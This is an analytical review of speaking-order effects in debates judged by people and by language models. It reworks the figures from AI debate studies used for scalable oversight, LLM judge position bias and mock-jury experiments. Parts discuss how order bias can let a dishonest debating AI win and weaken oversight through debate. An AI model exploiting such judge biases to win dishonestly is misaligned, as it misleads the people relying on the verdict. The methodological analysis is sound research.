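Suppose the two sides alternate and every speech has the same strength *w*. As in the earlier two-speech example, the judge starts at 0.5 and both sensitivities are 1. After one speech from each side, the last speaker is ahead, and the judge's belief differs by *w*² between the two orders.

A further exchange shrinks the existing gap to a fraction (1 − *w*)² of its size, because new speeches partly override old ones, but it also adds another *w*². After *n* exchanges the result is:

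gap = [*w*/(2 − *w*)] × [1 − (1 − *w*)^(2*n*)]

The second bracket approaches 1 as exchanges accumulate, so the gap approaches *w*/(2 − *w*).

With *w* = 0.3, the judge's belief in the first speaker's answer goes from 0.5 to 0.65, 0.455, 0.619, 0.433, 0.603 and 0.422 over six speeches. The second speaker's lead is 0.09 after two speeches and 0.156 after six, and it can never exceed 0.176. Extra rounds therefore slightly increase the advantage of speaking last, because the last speaker always replies just after the opponent has raised the judge's belief in the opposing answer, when there is more belief to remove.

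Alternation still keeps the gap much smaller than if each side spoke in one block. Three speeches of 0.3 in a row have a combined strength of 0.657, and one such block from each side would produce a gap of 0.43. Weaker closing speeches also reduce the gap, which would be 0.09 after six speeches if the strengths in the three exchanges were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

A judge who forms an opinion from the first speech and adjusts it only once would instead favour the first speaker. In the same six-speech debate, the first speech sets the anchor at 0.65. Of the other five, two support the first speaker and three oppose, so their average strength is −0.06. The judge finishes at 0.65 − 0.65 × 0.06, or about 0.61. This example weights the five speeches equally for illustration, but Hogarth and Einhorn allowed for other weightings.

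The table shows the judge's final belief in the first speaker's answer under each account, with *w* = 0.3.

| Speeches in the debate | Judge updates after every speech | Judge anchors on the first speech and adjusts once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 4 | 0.433 | 0.585 |
| 6 | 0.422 | 0.611 |
| Very many | 0.412 | 0.650 |

The two accounts agree when a debate has only two speeches, because the second speech gets its full weight under both. In longer debates, one account says that judges average the speeches after the first, which dilutes the last speech but leaves the anchor set by the first unchanged. More rounds therefore help the first speaker under that account and the last speaker under the other.

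A judge might also read both speeches in a round before changing their opinion. Two equally strong speeches would then cancel out, and neither debater would gain from speaking first or second.

These figures are degrees of belief, not win rates. If every judge started at 0.5 and followed the first account, the last speaker would win every debate, however small the lead. Real judges start with different opinions and rate speeches differently, so speaking order would change only some of their verdicts.

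When people give a single verdict on six speeches, the model predicts recency if the task is complex and primacy if it is simple. Following two competing accounts of an unfamiliar crime seems complex, so the last speaker would have the advantage.

### The detective-story debates

Participants in Liu and colleagues' study read a debate about a story, but not the story itself, and decided which of two suspects was guilty. The four stories were about a missing high-school quarterback and the thefts of a diamond necklace, a train passenger's briefcase and a school trophy. Participants opened the debate's six turns in sequence, waited for a short countdown on each, and could look back at earlier turns. They gave one verdict at the end and earned an extra 50 cents if it was right.

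Participants were right 63% of the time when the AI accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was larger among the 72 people who read a debate without added rhetorical tricks (75% versus 32%). The order effect was an exploratory finding, because Liu and colleagues did not preregister a hypothesis about speaking order.

Overall, participants chose the culprit only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. They chose the first speaker 61% of the time, and 71% in the debates without tricks. If speaking order caused this, it influenced their verdicts far more than actual guilt did.

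The 61% matches the anchoring account's 0.61 only by coincidence, since the 61% is a share of verdicts and the 0.61 is a belief calculated from an invented speech strength. Only the direction is comparable, and it fits a judge who anchors on the first speech better than one who updates after every speech.

This format could plausibly produce a primacy effect. The first speaker described the crime to people who knew nothing about it, and so had the first chance to supply a story, which both Spottswood and Conder and colleagues consider an advantage. Some participants may have skimmed the second speaker's account of the same events. The countdown would have let them read at 600 words a minute, although Liu and colleagues excluded 29 people whose overall speed was 400 or more. Participants could also look back, which made the task less demanding than following live speeches and might have made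 step-by-step updating less necessary.

### Order or story?

All of these explanations assume that order caused the gap. But no story appeared in both orders, so differences between the stories could have caused it instead.

The next table gives results for each story. The verdicts appear to come from the 242 participants whose written explanations the researchers analysed, not from the full sample. The last column uses votes by readers of the website that published the stories, who saw the full text. It gives the culprit's share of their guilty votes against the two suspects in the debate.

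| Story | Who spoke first | Correct verdicts | Verdicts for the first speaker | Culprit's share of website votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | Side accusing the culprit | 72% | 72% | 84% |
| Necklace | Side accusing the culprit | 66% | 66% | 53% |
| Briefcase | Side accusing the innocent suspect | 29% | 71% | 58% |
| Trophy | Side accusing the innocent suspect | 51% | 49% | 86% |

Accuracy differed by 22 points between the briefcase and trophy debates, although both had the same speaking order. That gap is as large as the overall difference that Liu and colleagues attribute to order. If debates can differ this much for reasons other than order, the quarterback and necklace debates could have been easier. Even if order had no effect, a random pair of the four stories would be the two easiest one time in six.

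The kind of evidence participants relied on also differed between debates. Among participants who explained their verdicts, 53 of 110 relied mainly on physical evidence in the quarterback and necklace debates, compared with 3 of 132 in the other two. In the necklace debate, where the culprit's pointed heels could have marked the bedroom carpet, participants who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the others. But in the quarterback debate, those who relied on physical evidence were slightly less accurate than the rest, so the difference in evidence cannot explain the whole result.

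The website votes count against the simplest version of the objection. Readers of the full stories were no worse at identifying the culprit in the briefcase and trophy cases (an average of 72% of votes) than in the other two (68%). If participants had voted as these readers did, the first speaker would have won about 48% of verdicts across the four stories, not 61%. Six language models that judged the debates without tricks also chose the culprit more often in the briefcase and trophy cases, though they may have position biases too.

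But a mystery that is easy to solve from the full story can be hard to solve from a debate about it. A language model selected the facts that each debater used. In the trophy case, for example, the innocent suspect was on stage in front of the whole school during the theft. Website readers could notice this themselves, while participants depended on a debater to point it out and explain why it mattered. The votes therefore weaken story difficulty as an explanation, but they don't rule out differences in how well the debates presented each case.

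Liu and colleagues say that balancing the speaking order allowed position effects to be "estimated without confounding". They are right that position was unrelated to truth across the four stories, since the culprit's accuser spoke first in two and second in two. Position was also unrelated to which side used the rhetorical tricks. But within each story, the side accusing a given suspect always spoke in the same position, and balancing the order across four stories can't separate the effect of position from the effect of which suspect was accused.

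The confidence interval for the overall difference, about 12 to 32 points, doesn't account for this problem either. Its calculation treats the 369 participants as independent, which would be reasonable if chance variation came only from which people took part. But about 90 people judged each story, and everyone who judged the same story saw the same side go first. Even with 100,000 participants and an extremely narrow interval, differences between the four stories could still explain the result.

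A more cautious calculation treats each story as one observation. The first speaker's average share of the verdicts in the table is 64.5%, with a margin of error of about 17 points. This is compatible with a large primacy effect, no effect, or a very small recency effect.

Participants also chose the side using a rhetorical trick 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. This 17-point difference only shows again that participants preferred the first speaker, who won 58% of these debates, so it isn't separate confirmation. The comparison uses the same stories throughout, because every story included debates with tricks on each side. However, the first speaker in each story accused the same suspect every time, so if those suspects were easier to accuse, the first speaker would do better whether or not it used a trick.

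Running every story in both orders would have solved the problem, and it would have been unusually easy because the speeches barely depended on each other. The researchers told the debaters not to answer their opponent in the third and fourth turns. In the last two turns, debaters answered a fixed statement of the opponent's claim rather than the opponent's actual words. A second speaker therefore gained little from having heard the first, so swapping the speeches would have measured the effect of position almost on its own.

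If the 369 people had been divided evenly between the two orders of each story, the margin of error would have been about 10 points, small enough to detect a 22-point effect in those stories. Using 40 stories with about nine readers each would also have shown whether the effect holds across different cases. The study is suggestive evidence for a primacy effect in short written debates, but the 22-point figure is not a reliable estimate of its size.

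### How other studies ordered the speeches

Other studies did more to prevent position from favouring one answer, but their main results do not measure the effect of position. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people to answer questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Two language models with access to the story argued for different answers over three rounds, and could support their claims with verified quotations. In each round the models wrote at the same time, seeing only the arguments from earlier rounds.

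In debates judged by people, Khan and colleagues randomised which debater argued for which answer and where each answer appeared. These judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. The researchers also had language model judges give two verdicts on every debate, one in each order. This is harder to do with people, because someone who has just judged a debate will remember it when the sides swap.

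The main text of the paper does not report human accuracy by the correct side's position, so the 88% average could mean 88% in both positions, or 94% in one and 82% in the other. If the correct side appeared equally often in each position, the gap could be at most 24 points, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The 43-point gap in Liu and colleagues' debates without tricks was possible only because average accuracy was lower.

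This suggests that order matters most when the arguments leave judges unsure. Khan and colleagues' judges could rely on verified quotations and had practised for weeks before the final test. Liu and colleagues' participants each had one practice round and then judged a single debate.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of question. They mainly studied human debaters, most from New York University's debate team, as stand-ins for future AI systems, but also ran debates with GPT-4. They randomly assigned debaters A and B to the two answers, one of which was correct. Both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time. The judge then commented, A spoke and B replied, in repeated rounds until the judge ended the debate.

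Debater B could answer Debater A within each later round and also had the last word. Random assignment gave this advantage to the correct side about half the time. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of the debates between people, an average that includes both debates where the correct side was Debater A and debates where it was Debater B.

The judge saw A's speech only after B had also finished. Michael and colleagues introduced this rule because the dishonest debater often took longer to write, so the delay could have revealed who was lying. The rule may also have reduced any order effect, since the judge gave a probability only after seeing both speeches. Two equally strong speeches would have cancelled out if judges treated each round as a single item, but the last speaker would still have had an advantage if judges changed their minds while reading.

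Letting judges decide when to stop a debate also gives extra influence to the latest round, but not necessarily to the debater who spoke last in it. In 33% of the judges' mistakes, they had ended the debate after only one round or immediately after changing their preferred answer, so the debaters could not respond to their final reasoning.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) studied judges who already had strong opinions. The judges were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over whether a factual claim, such as one about cloth masks, was true. The paper describes the debaters as arguing simultaneously, but in each of the three rounds debater A went first, then debater B, then the judge, who could ask questions.

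Across 448 sessions, accuracy rose from 63% before the debate to 70% afterwards. Participants with mainstream beliefs changed their answer in 24% of sessions, and those with sceptical beliefs did so in 28%.

People who already hold an opinion should be less likely to anchor on the first speech. In the belief-adjustment model, an earlier opinion removes the order effect for judges who adjust only once and weight every speech equally, but does not change it for judges who update after each speech. Rahman and colleagues' participants could be a good group for testing these predictions, provided each claim appeared both with the "true" side first and with the "false" side first. If one side always opened, researchers could not distinguish a preference for the first speaker from a general tendency to believe or doubt claims.

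Existing data might be enough for a first test of order effects. Khan and colleagues' final test collected 953 human judgments across two debate formats and two formats with a single AI adviser. If about half of those judgments came from debates, a comparison of the two positions would have a margin of error of around 6 percentage points. Michael and colleagues also released their debates, but in their format any difference between A and B would include B's advantage in replying.

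### Writing at the same time

When both debaters write at the same time, neither has the advantage of replying to the other within a round. But each can make a new claim in the final round that the other cannot answer.

Having debaters write simultaneously removes an advantage that comes from what they know, but judges still have to read one speech before the other, so the bias from reading order remains. If judges update after every speech, the model's prediction is unchanged, and whoever appears second in the last round has the same 16-point advantage after six speeches of strength 0.3.

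Order bias is much easier to measure when debaters write their speeches simultaneously, because researchers can swap the two speeches in a round without changing a word. Khan and colleagues also reordered the speeches to show each debater a transcript with its own arguments first. In a sequential debate, this would put a reply before the argument it answers.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used simultaneous speeches and swapped the arguments within each round to reduce position bias, giving 200 debates in total. It avoided sequential speeches because earlier evidence suggested they could bias the judge towards the second speaker. For example, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, the second debater won more than half of sequential debates, even with counterbalancing.

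That result may come from the advantage of replying rather than from a bias in the judge. In Liu and colleagues' debates, the second speaker had very little chance to reply to what the first had written, which might help explain why the first speaker had the advantage there, if the effect was real.

A drawback of simultaneous writing is that debaters can't respond to a false claim until the next round, and can't respond at all to one made in the final round. A three-round debate therefore gives each side only two chances to answer the other. In a sequential debate, only the last speech goes unanswered.

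Researchers could also alternate which side speaks first in each round. With six speeches of strength 0.3 in the order A, B, B, A, A, B, a judge who updates after every speech would favour the last speaker by about 7 points, down from the usual 16. But a judge who anchors on A's first speech and averages the rest would still favour A by 22 points, because reordering the later speeches does not change their average. Showing different judges different orders balances the advantage in both cases.

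### When position affects accuracy

Neither primacy nor recency inherently favours the truth. If researchers assign speaking order at random, the effect helps the honest debater in half the debates and hurts them in the other half. Suppose unbiased judges would choose the honest side 80% of the time, and speaking first doubles a debater's odds of winning. The honest debater would then win 89% of debates when speaking first and 67% when speaking second. Average accuracy would be 78%, only 2 points lower than without the bias.

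Even if speaking order were assigned at random, order effects would still make individual verdicts less reliable. If developers trained AI systems on these verdicts, random assignment would prevent the bias from consistently rewarding dishonesty, but training would need more debates to distinguish good arguments from those that won because of when they were presented.

The problem is more serious when the honest side always speaks in the same position on a question. In Liu and colleagues' briefcase debates, the side accusing the innocent suspect always went first, and only 29% of participants in the analysed group chose the culprit. Asking more people would make the result worse, because if each person had a 29% chance of being right, a majority of a nine-person panel would choose the culprit only about 9% of the time. Having half the panel hear each order would help if the order caused the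 mistakes, but not if the debaters had made the wrong suspect look guilty.

The rules of a debate can also link truth to speaking order. Suppose the first debater chooses which answer to defend and the second must defend the other. If true answers are easier to defend, the first debater will usually choose the true one. A judge who anchors on the first speech would then be right more often, while a judge who updates after every speech would tend to favour the false answer. Adding more rounds would not correct this.

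## AI debates judged by language models

AI researchers use the term "position bias" for at least three different things:

- A judge may favour the side that spoke last, which is a recency effect.
- A judge may favour the answer that the prompt lists second, which is list-position bias.
- In a discussion where AI agents can revise their own answers, the agent that speaks first may win the others over before anyone reaches a verdict.

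Early language model judges tended to favour the last speaker, whereas the people in Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues' detective-story study favoured the first.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges

Liu, Liu and He tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on about 1,300 debates from debate.org. They chose the debates so that Pro spoke last in half of them and Con in the other half, and so that the site's voters had picked the last speaker in exactly half of the debates in each set. A model that always agreed with the voters would therefore show no order effect. The table shows the results for prompts that labeled the sides A and B.

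| Judge | Chose Pro when Pro spoke last | Chose Pro when Con spoke last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.6% (389 of 642) | 33.5% (215 of 642) | 27 points |
| GPT-4 | 55.2% (359 of 650) | 45.1% (293 of 649) | 10 points |

Each gap has a margin of error of about 5 points. Liu, Liu and He repeated the test with other names for the sides and found a recency effect every time, of 26–34 points for GPT-3.5 and 6–10 points for GPT-4. GPT-4 also favoured the last speaker in a smaller set of 52 much longer debates.

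These gaps come from comparing different debates, not from showing the models the same speeches in two orders. Con spoke last in about 78% of the site's debates, so the ones that Pro closed may be unusual in other ways. Balancing the voters' verdicts helps, because it makes the two sides about equally strong as judged by the voters. It also removes some of the advantage of replying, since the voters read the same replies.

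But the voters may also have had a recency bias. If so, some last speakers won the vote with the weaker case, while those who lost did so despite the bias in their favour. The last speakers in the balanced set would then have weaker cases on average than the first speakers, and an unbiased model would favour the first speakers. The true recency effect in the two models would therefore be larger than the table suggests.

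A model can agree with human voters often and still have an order effect. On debates sampled in their original proportions, GPT-4 agreed with debate.org voters 86% of the time and GPT-3.5 82%. Two of the researchers, who each judged 75 debates, agreed with the voters 77% and 79% of the time. The voters usually favoured the last speaker, so a model that also favoured the last speaker would agree with them often partly for that reason.

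### Listing order and labels

Liu, Liu and He measured list-position bias separately by changing which side the prompt named first when it asked for a verdict. They compared prompts that always named Con second with prompts that shuffled the two names. Always naming Con second moved 54 of GPT-4's verdicts to Con and 6 to Pro, a net shift of nearly 4 percentage points toward Con. Shuffling already puts Con second about half the time, so moving Con from always first to always second would change the result by roughly 7 points. The same calculation gives about 9 points for GPT-3.5.

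For GPT-4, the order in which the prompt named the sides mattered nearly as much as which side spoke last. But naming order can't explain GPT-3.5's 27-point gap, because the prompt always named Pro first, regardless of which side spoke last.

The labels could matter even more. GPT-3.5 chose Pro in 23% of debates when the prompt called Pro "1" and Con "-1", and in 63% when the labels were swapped. The letters M and N produced very little bias, perhaps because people rarely use them to rank things.

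Asking the model for an explanation may not solve these problems. In a pilot test, Liu, Liu and He told GPT-3.5 to evaluate the debate before naming a winner, and its verdicts moved towards Pro. They suspected that the instruction had added a new bias in the opposite direction instead of removing the old one.

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) found more encouraging results on a different task, ranking the arguments in a debate. The paper compared the models' rankings with those from a formal method that scores each argument using the arguments that support and attack it. With simple instructions, the models' performance depended on whether an argument came early or late. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning reduced this difference. The models did not choose a winner, so this is only indirect evidence that better prompts would reduce an order effect on verdicts.

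### Four-team debates

GPT-4's preference for the last speaker was much stronger in Liang and colleagues' test on 22 British Parliamentary debates. GPT-4 judged each debate three times and chose the closing opposition, which speaks last, in 56 of the 66 verdicts. It chose the closing government in the other 10 and never chose either opening team. If it had picked one of the real winners each time, it would have chosen the closing opposition about 10 or 11 times.

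GPT-4 was right in 35% of its verdicts. Choosing a team at random would have been right about 43% of the time, because most of these debates had two winners.

Liang and colleagues suggest that when the arguments are similarly strong, a model finds the last speaker more convincing because nobody has refuted that speaker. This is plausible, but the last speaker is always the closing opposition, so GPT-4 could have been responding to something about that role other than its position. The 66 verdicts also come from only 22 debates, so they provide much less information than verdicts on 66 separate debates would.

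Their own system, Debatrix, chose the closing opposition in only 17 of 66 verdicts and was right 52% of the time. It analyses one speech at a time, keeps notes, and reaches a verdict from the notes. The belief-adjustment model's prediction of more recency in step-by-step judgment doesn't clearly apply to Debatrix, because it makes notes instead of updating an opinion about who is winning.

The comparison doesn't show that taking notes removed the bias either, because Debatrix also used ChatGPT, a weaker model than GPT-4, and analysed arguments, sources, language and clash separately. Another version of Debatrix reread the raw text of earlier speeches instead of using notes, and it favoured the opening teams in 29 of the 44 verdicts it completed.

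### Do newer models have the same biases?

List-position bias is very small in some newer models, but not all. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) presented pairs of answers in both orders and measured how far the first-listed answer's win rate was from 50%. Doubling that distance gives the change in an answer's win rate when it moves from one position to the other, which can be compared with the gaps above.

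| Model | Distance from 50% | Full gap between positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 points | 8.2 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 points | 38.4 points |

Small and cheap models were generally the most biased. Newer models were not always less biased than older ones, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had more bias than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models designed to reason at length were also biased, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, which missed the researchers' target of less than 5 percentage points from 50%.

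The size of the bias also depends on the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) swapped the order of summaries in pairs and counted the cases in which this affected a model's choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such cases. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o-mini chose the second summary in 273 of its 329 cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 cases, and it chose the second summary in 68 and the first in 38.

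*WARP* (2026) reports the opposite bias, a preference for the first answer, in a panel of five models that included Claude Sonnet 4. It counts a verdict as a tie if the verdict changes when the answers swap places, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a tie rate of 46%. Yet the same model was less than 1 percentage point from 50% in *Reliability without Validity*.

These two results don't necessarily conflict. A model that picks whichever answer comes first in 20% of pairs and whichever comes second in another 20% has no overall position bias, but 40% of its verdicts still depend on the order. A tie rate therefore shows how often a judge is inconsistent, but not which position it favours. Ties are also more common when the answers are about equally good.

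None of these three tests involved debates. In a comparison of two answers, the one listed second is usually also read second, so reading order and listing order change together. The small gaps for the strongest models are a reason to expect less bias in debates too, but they don't show that the recency effect has disappeared. In a long debate, the last speaker can rebut everything that came before, which isn't possible when two answers are written separately.

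### Running the debate again in the other order

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Claude 3.5 Haiku judged debates between four stronger models about moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. Each of the six pairs of models held 290 sequential debates. The second debater won significantly more than half of the debates in every pairing except OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

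Reversing the order required new speeches, so Claude 3.5 Haiku may have been favouring good replies rather than a particular position. Position could also have changed only a limited number of verdicts, because the judge favoured the same answer in an average of about 86% of the sequential debates on each question.

Han, Zheng and Tang (2025), in *Debate-to-Detect*, found much less sensitivity to order. In their system, copies of GPT-4o argue over whether a news item is real or fake, and the side arguing that it is real normally speaks first. Five judge agents each score one criterion, such as factuality or clarity, by dividing seven points between the sides. The side with the higher total wins.

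When Han and colleagues reversed the order for 100 fake and 100 real items, the verdict changed for 7 of the fake items and 5 of the real ones. They do not report which position gained. Each side's win rate could have changed by anywhere from 0 percentage points, if the 12 changes were evenly split, to 6, if they all went to the same side.

Some of those 12 changes were probably due to chance, since language models can write different speeches each time. In a separate test, Han and colleagues kept the order but renamed the sides "Supporter" and "Skeptic", which changed 9 verdicts. With so few changes, 12 and 9 are too close to show that reversing the order mattered more than renaming the sides. In both tests, the changed verdicts shifted by 5 points or less out of 35, so they were probably close to begin with.

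The low sensitivity could come from the scoring system, the use of several judges, or the task. If a judge model would label a news story false even without the debate, who speaks last is unlikely to change its verdict.

### When the speakers can change their minds

Some debate systems choose an answer by majority instead of using a separate judge. Several agents discuss a question, and each can revise its answer before the final count. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, studied groups of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, with the stronger agent either before or after both weaker ones. The researchers tested ten pairings of models on 798 multiple-choice questions.

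Each model first answered the questions on its own. When the stronger and weaker models disagreed in these initial answers and the group ended up with one of their two answers, it was the stronger model's answer in 79.8% of cases if that model went first and 58.8% if it went last.

Accuracy changed much less, from 68.8% when the stronger agent spoke first to 66.4% when it spoke last. About 45% of questions counted as disagreements, so a 21-point change in influence changed the group's answer on about 9 questions in 100. If the stronger model had been right and the weaker one wrong on all of these, accuracy would have changed by about 9 points, not 2.3. In many cases the weaker model must have been right, or both must have been wrong.

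Xu and colleagues call this a first-speaker bias, but it is not a primacy effect in a judge. The order changes what the speakers say, whereas a judge's order effect is a change in the verdict on the same speeches. Suppose the stronger model would answer B on its own and the weaker model would answer C. The two weaker agents speak first and argue for C. The stronger agent reads their arguments, gives up B and also argues for C. An outside judge with no position bias would then still choose C, because nobody is defending B.

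In most AI debates, the debaters have to defend the answers they have chosen or been given, so they can't conform in this way.

Another experiment by Xu and colleagues supports the idea that agents were conforming. When the stronger agent spoke last, telling it to be less agreeable raised its influence by 9.6 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6 points. Telling it to be more agreeable lowered its influence by 11.1 points and accuracy by 5.1 points. Speaking order mattered less when the stronger model was much more capable than the weaker one, perhaps because the stronger model was less likely to change its answer.

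Speaking first may not be the whole explanation, however. A stronger agent that spoke last had already heard two other agents, which usually agreed if they were copies of the same model. Being outnumbered, as well as hearing another answer first, could have pushed it to conform. Putting the stronger agent between the two weaker ones would help separate these explanations.

Xu and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues that varied the position of independently written opinions in the text agents read before updating their answers. Opinions placed later had more influence. This is closer to a recency effect, because the opinions stayed the same. So the first speaker can have the most influence on a conversation even if models give more weight to whatever they read last.

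An early speaker's influence may also fade. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025), three agents debated as a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American, in all six speaking orders. Another model rated each agent's attitude after every round. Early in the debates, all three agents leaned further right if the Republican had opened and further left if the Democrat had. Speaking order significantly affected average attitudes on abortion, climate change and gun violence, but this effect had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks, after ten rounds of discussion.

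Bandaru and colleagues' agents had political identities to maintain, while Xu and colleagues' agents were trying to find a correct answer. This may be why the first speaker's influence lasted in one study and faded in the other. Neither study measured whether a judge would have reached a different verdict.

### How to test a model judge

As with human judges, a researcher can swap the order of two independently written cases and see whether the verdict changes. With a model judge, the researcher should also swap the order in which the prompt names the sides when asking for a verdict, which gives four versions of each debate. The table shows invented win rates for side A.

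| | Prompt names A first | Prompt names A second |
|---|---|---|
| A speaks first | 40% | 50% |
| A speaks last | 55% | 65% |

A does 15 points better when it speaks last, regardless of the order in which the prompt names the sides, so the judge has a 15-point recency effect. A also does 10 points better when the prompt names it second, which is list-position bias. A researcher who swapped the speaking order and the naming order together would compare 40% with 65% and report a single 25-point bias. If the judge instead preferred the side named first by 15 points, the two biases would cancel and the researcher would find no bias. Swapping the labels as well would prevent a preference for "B" from distorting the results.

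Showing the judge the same debate in both orders also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose a model judges 1,000 debates in each order. It picks the same side both times in 850 debates, whichever side spoke last in 100, and whichever side spoke first in 50. The recency effect is 5 points, with a margin of error of about 2.4. Using a different set of 1,000 debates for each order would require the same number of verdicts, but the margin would be about 4.4 points. The researcher should also repeat some prompts unchanged to see how often the verdict changes by chance.

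Swapping the order of the speeches doesn't work as a test in a sequential debate, because the judge would read a reply before the argument it answers. If A opened the original debate, B could open a new one, but A would then write the reply instead of B. A different verdict could come from the new speeches, the new order or both.

Simultaneous debates avoid this problem and let the researcher choose which rounds to swap. Swapping the speeches in every round changes both who opens and who closes. Swapping only the first round changes only who opens, and swapping only the last round changes only who closes. With at least two rounds, the researcher can therefore measure the advantages of opening and closing separately.

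Comparing the two formats could also give a rough estimate of how much replying helps. Suppose a side's win rate is 20 percentage points higher when it speaks second in newly generated sequential debates, but only 5 points higher when the judge reads the same simultaneous speeches with that side's second. About 15 points would come from being able to reply, if the judge's order bias is the same in both formats.

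## How large order effects are and whether they replicate

The largest well-supported order effect on mock jurors' verdicts is the 26-point recency effect in Engel and colleagues' theft case. Several other experiments found no order effect on verdicts, but most had too few participants to rule out an effect of 15 or 20 points. Attempts to replicate the older findings have had mixed success.

### Verdicts on one scale

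The table compares experiments that varied which side's evidence or speech came first. In one of them, *Law and order effects* (2022), Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave law students evidence about a murder. The gap is the difference between the two orders in conviction rates or, for the AI debates, in how often participants chose the culprit.

| Experiment | People per order | What changed places | When people judged | Direction | Gap in verdicts (points) |
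|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engel and colleagues, second experiment | About 110 | Nearly all of each side's evidence | At the end; half also stated a leaning midway | Recency | 26 ± 13 |
| Qiao and Lagnado, step-by-step group | About 40 | Blocks of four items | After each item | Recency | About 28 ± 21 |
| Qiao and Lagnado, block group | 39 | Blocks of four items | After each block | None detected | Up to 10 ± 22 |
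| Qiao and Lagnado, second study | 45 and 48 | Blocks of four items | After each item, then once for the last block | None detected | Up to 8 ± 20 |
| Maegherman and colleagues | About 70 | Blocks of two items | Before the evidence and after each block | None detected | Up to 14 ± 17 |
| Marshall | About 130 | One strong item per side, among four neutral ones | After each item | None detected | Up to 11 ± 11 |
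| Liu and colleagues, AI debates | About 185 | Which side spoke first, but in different stories | At the end | Primacy, if order was the cause | 22 ± 10, ignoring differences between stories |

Qiao and Lagnado, like Maegherman and colleagues, show conviction rates only in charts, so the table gives gaps estimated from their test statistics. If the two groups are equal in size and half of all participants convict, the gap is √(χ²/N), where χ² is the test statistic and N is the number of people. For the step-by-step group, this is √(6.46/81), or 28 percentage points. The gap would be smaller if far fewer or far more than half convicted. Maegherman and colleagues' test compared four orders at once, so it gives only an upper limit on the gap between the two orders in the table. Marshall's limit is roughly the smallest gap that would have been statistically significant with her sample.

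Both experiments that detected an order effect on verdicts in a court case found a recency effect. Only the AI debates suggest primacy, and order may not have caused the difference in those debates.

The estimates of the larger effects are imprecise. Qiao and Lagnado's effect could be anywhere from 7 to 49 points, and Engel and colleagues' from 13 to 39. The null results are imprecise too. A single recency effect of about 15 points could have produced all six courtroom results, if the differences too small to detect also favoured the side heard last. Average guilt ratings did favour that side in all of Qiao and Lagnado's groups and in Maegherman's.

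The table omits Stone's primacy effect and Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli's recency effect because Engel and colleagues' review gives the direction of each effect but not its size.

### Ratings moved, but convictions did not

In a study by Maegherman and colleagues, students read about a taxi driver who had been shot in his car. The police had arrested a man with a history of violence, but nothing yet linked him to the crime. The students then saw four pieces of evidence in two successive pairs: an eyewitness identification and comparisons of hair, shoeprints and CCTV footage. Each piece had an incriminating and an exonerating version. The researchers had tested the items beforehand to make them about equally strong.

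The researchers had preregistered a prediction of primacy, meaning that they recorded it publicly in advance. They thought that students who saw only incriminating evidence at first would come to believe the suspect was guilty and resist the exonerating evidence. Instead, the study found a recency effect of 10 points on a 100-point scale, with a margin of error of about 8. The average final rating of guilt was 52.5 when the incriminating evidence came last and 42.3 when it came first.

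The recency effect is smaller than the belief-adjustment model predicts. When they came first, the two incriminating items moved the students 46% of the way to certainty of guilt, and the two exonerating items removed 44% of their belief in guilt. Multiplying these percentages gives a predicted gap of 20 points between the two orders, twice the actual gap. The incriminating evidence had nearly the same effect in both positions, multiplying the odds of guilt by 2.9 when it came first and 3.0 when it came last. The exonerating evidence multiplied the odds by 0.40 when it came first and 0.30 when it came last. Most of the recency effect therefore came from one side's evidence, as it did with the physicians in Bergus's study.

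The order of evidence had no significant effect on convictions (p = 0.46). Maegherman and colleagues suggest that a recency effect may therefore have limited practical consequences. However, their experiment was a weak test of this, because with 70 people in each order, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in conviction rates only if the difference was at least about 24 percentage points.

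A 10-point difference in ratings would probably produce a smaller gap than that. If the ratings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 23, close to the actual figure, and students convicted when their rating exceeded 80, about 12% would convict with the incriminating evidence last and 5% with it first, a gap of 7 percentage points. With a threshold of 47, midway between the two average ratings, the gap would be about 18 percentage points. The experiment could easily have missed a gap of either size.

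Qiao and Lagnado found recency in verdicts as well as ratings. They suggest that the larger amount of evidence in their study may explain why their result differs from Maegherman's. Chance could also explain the difference. If Maegherman's gap was in the direction of recency, the two studies' gaps differ by 14 to 28 points, with a margin of error of about 27 points.

### How many people a study needs

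When about half of participants convict, a study needs roughly 3.92/*d*² people in each order to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of *d* (as a proportion). Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many people. The last column below shows how often a study with 40 people in each order, like Qiao and Lagnado's, would detect the same gap.

| True gap in verdicts | People needed per order | Chance of detection with 40 per order |
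|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 98 | 43% |
| 10 points | 392 | 15% |
| 5 points | 1,568 | 7% |

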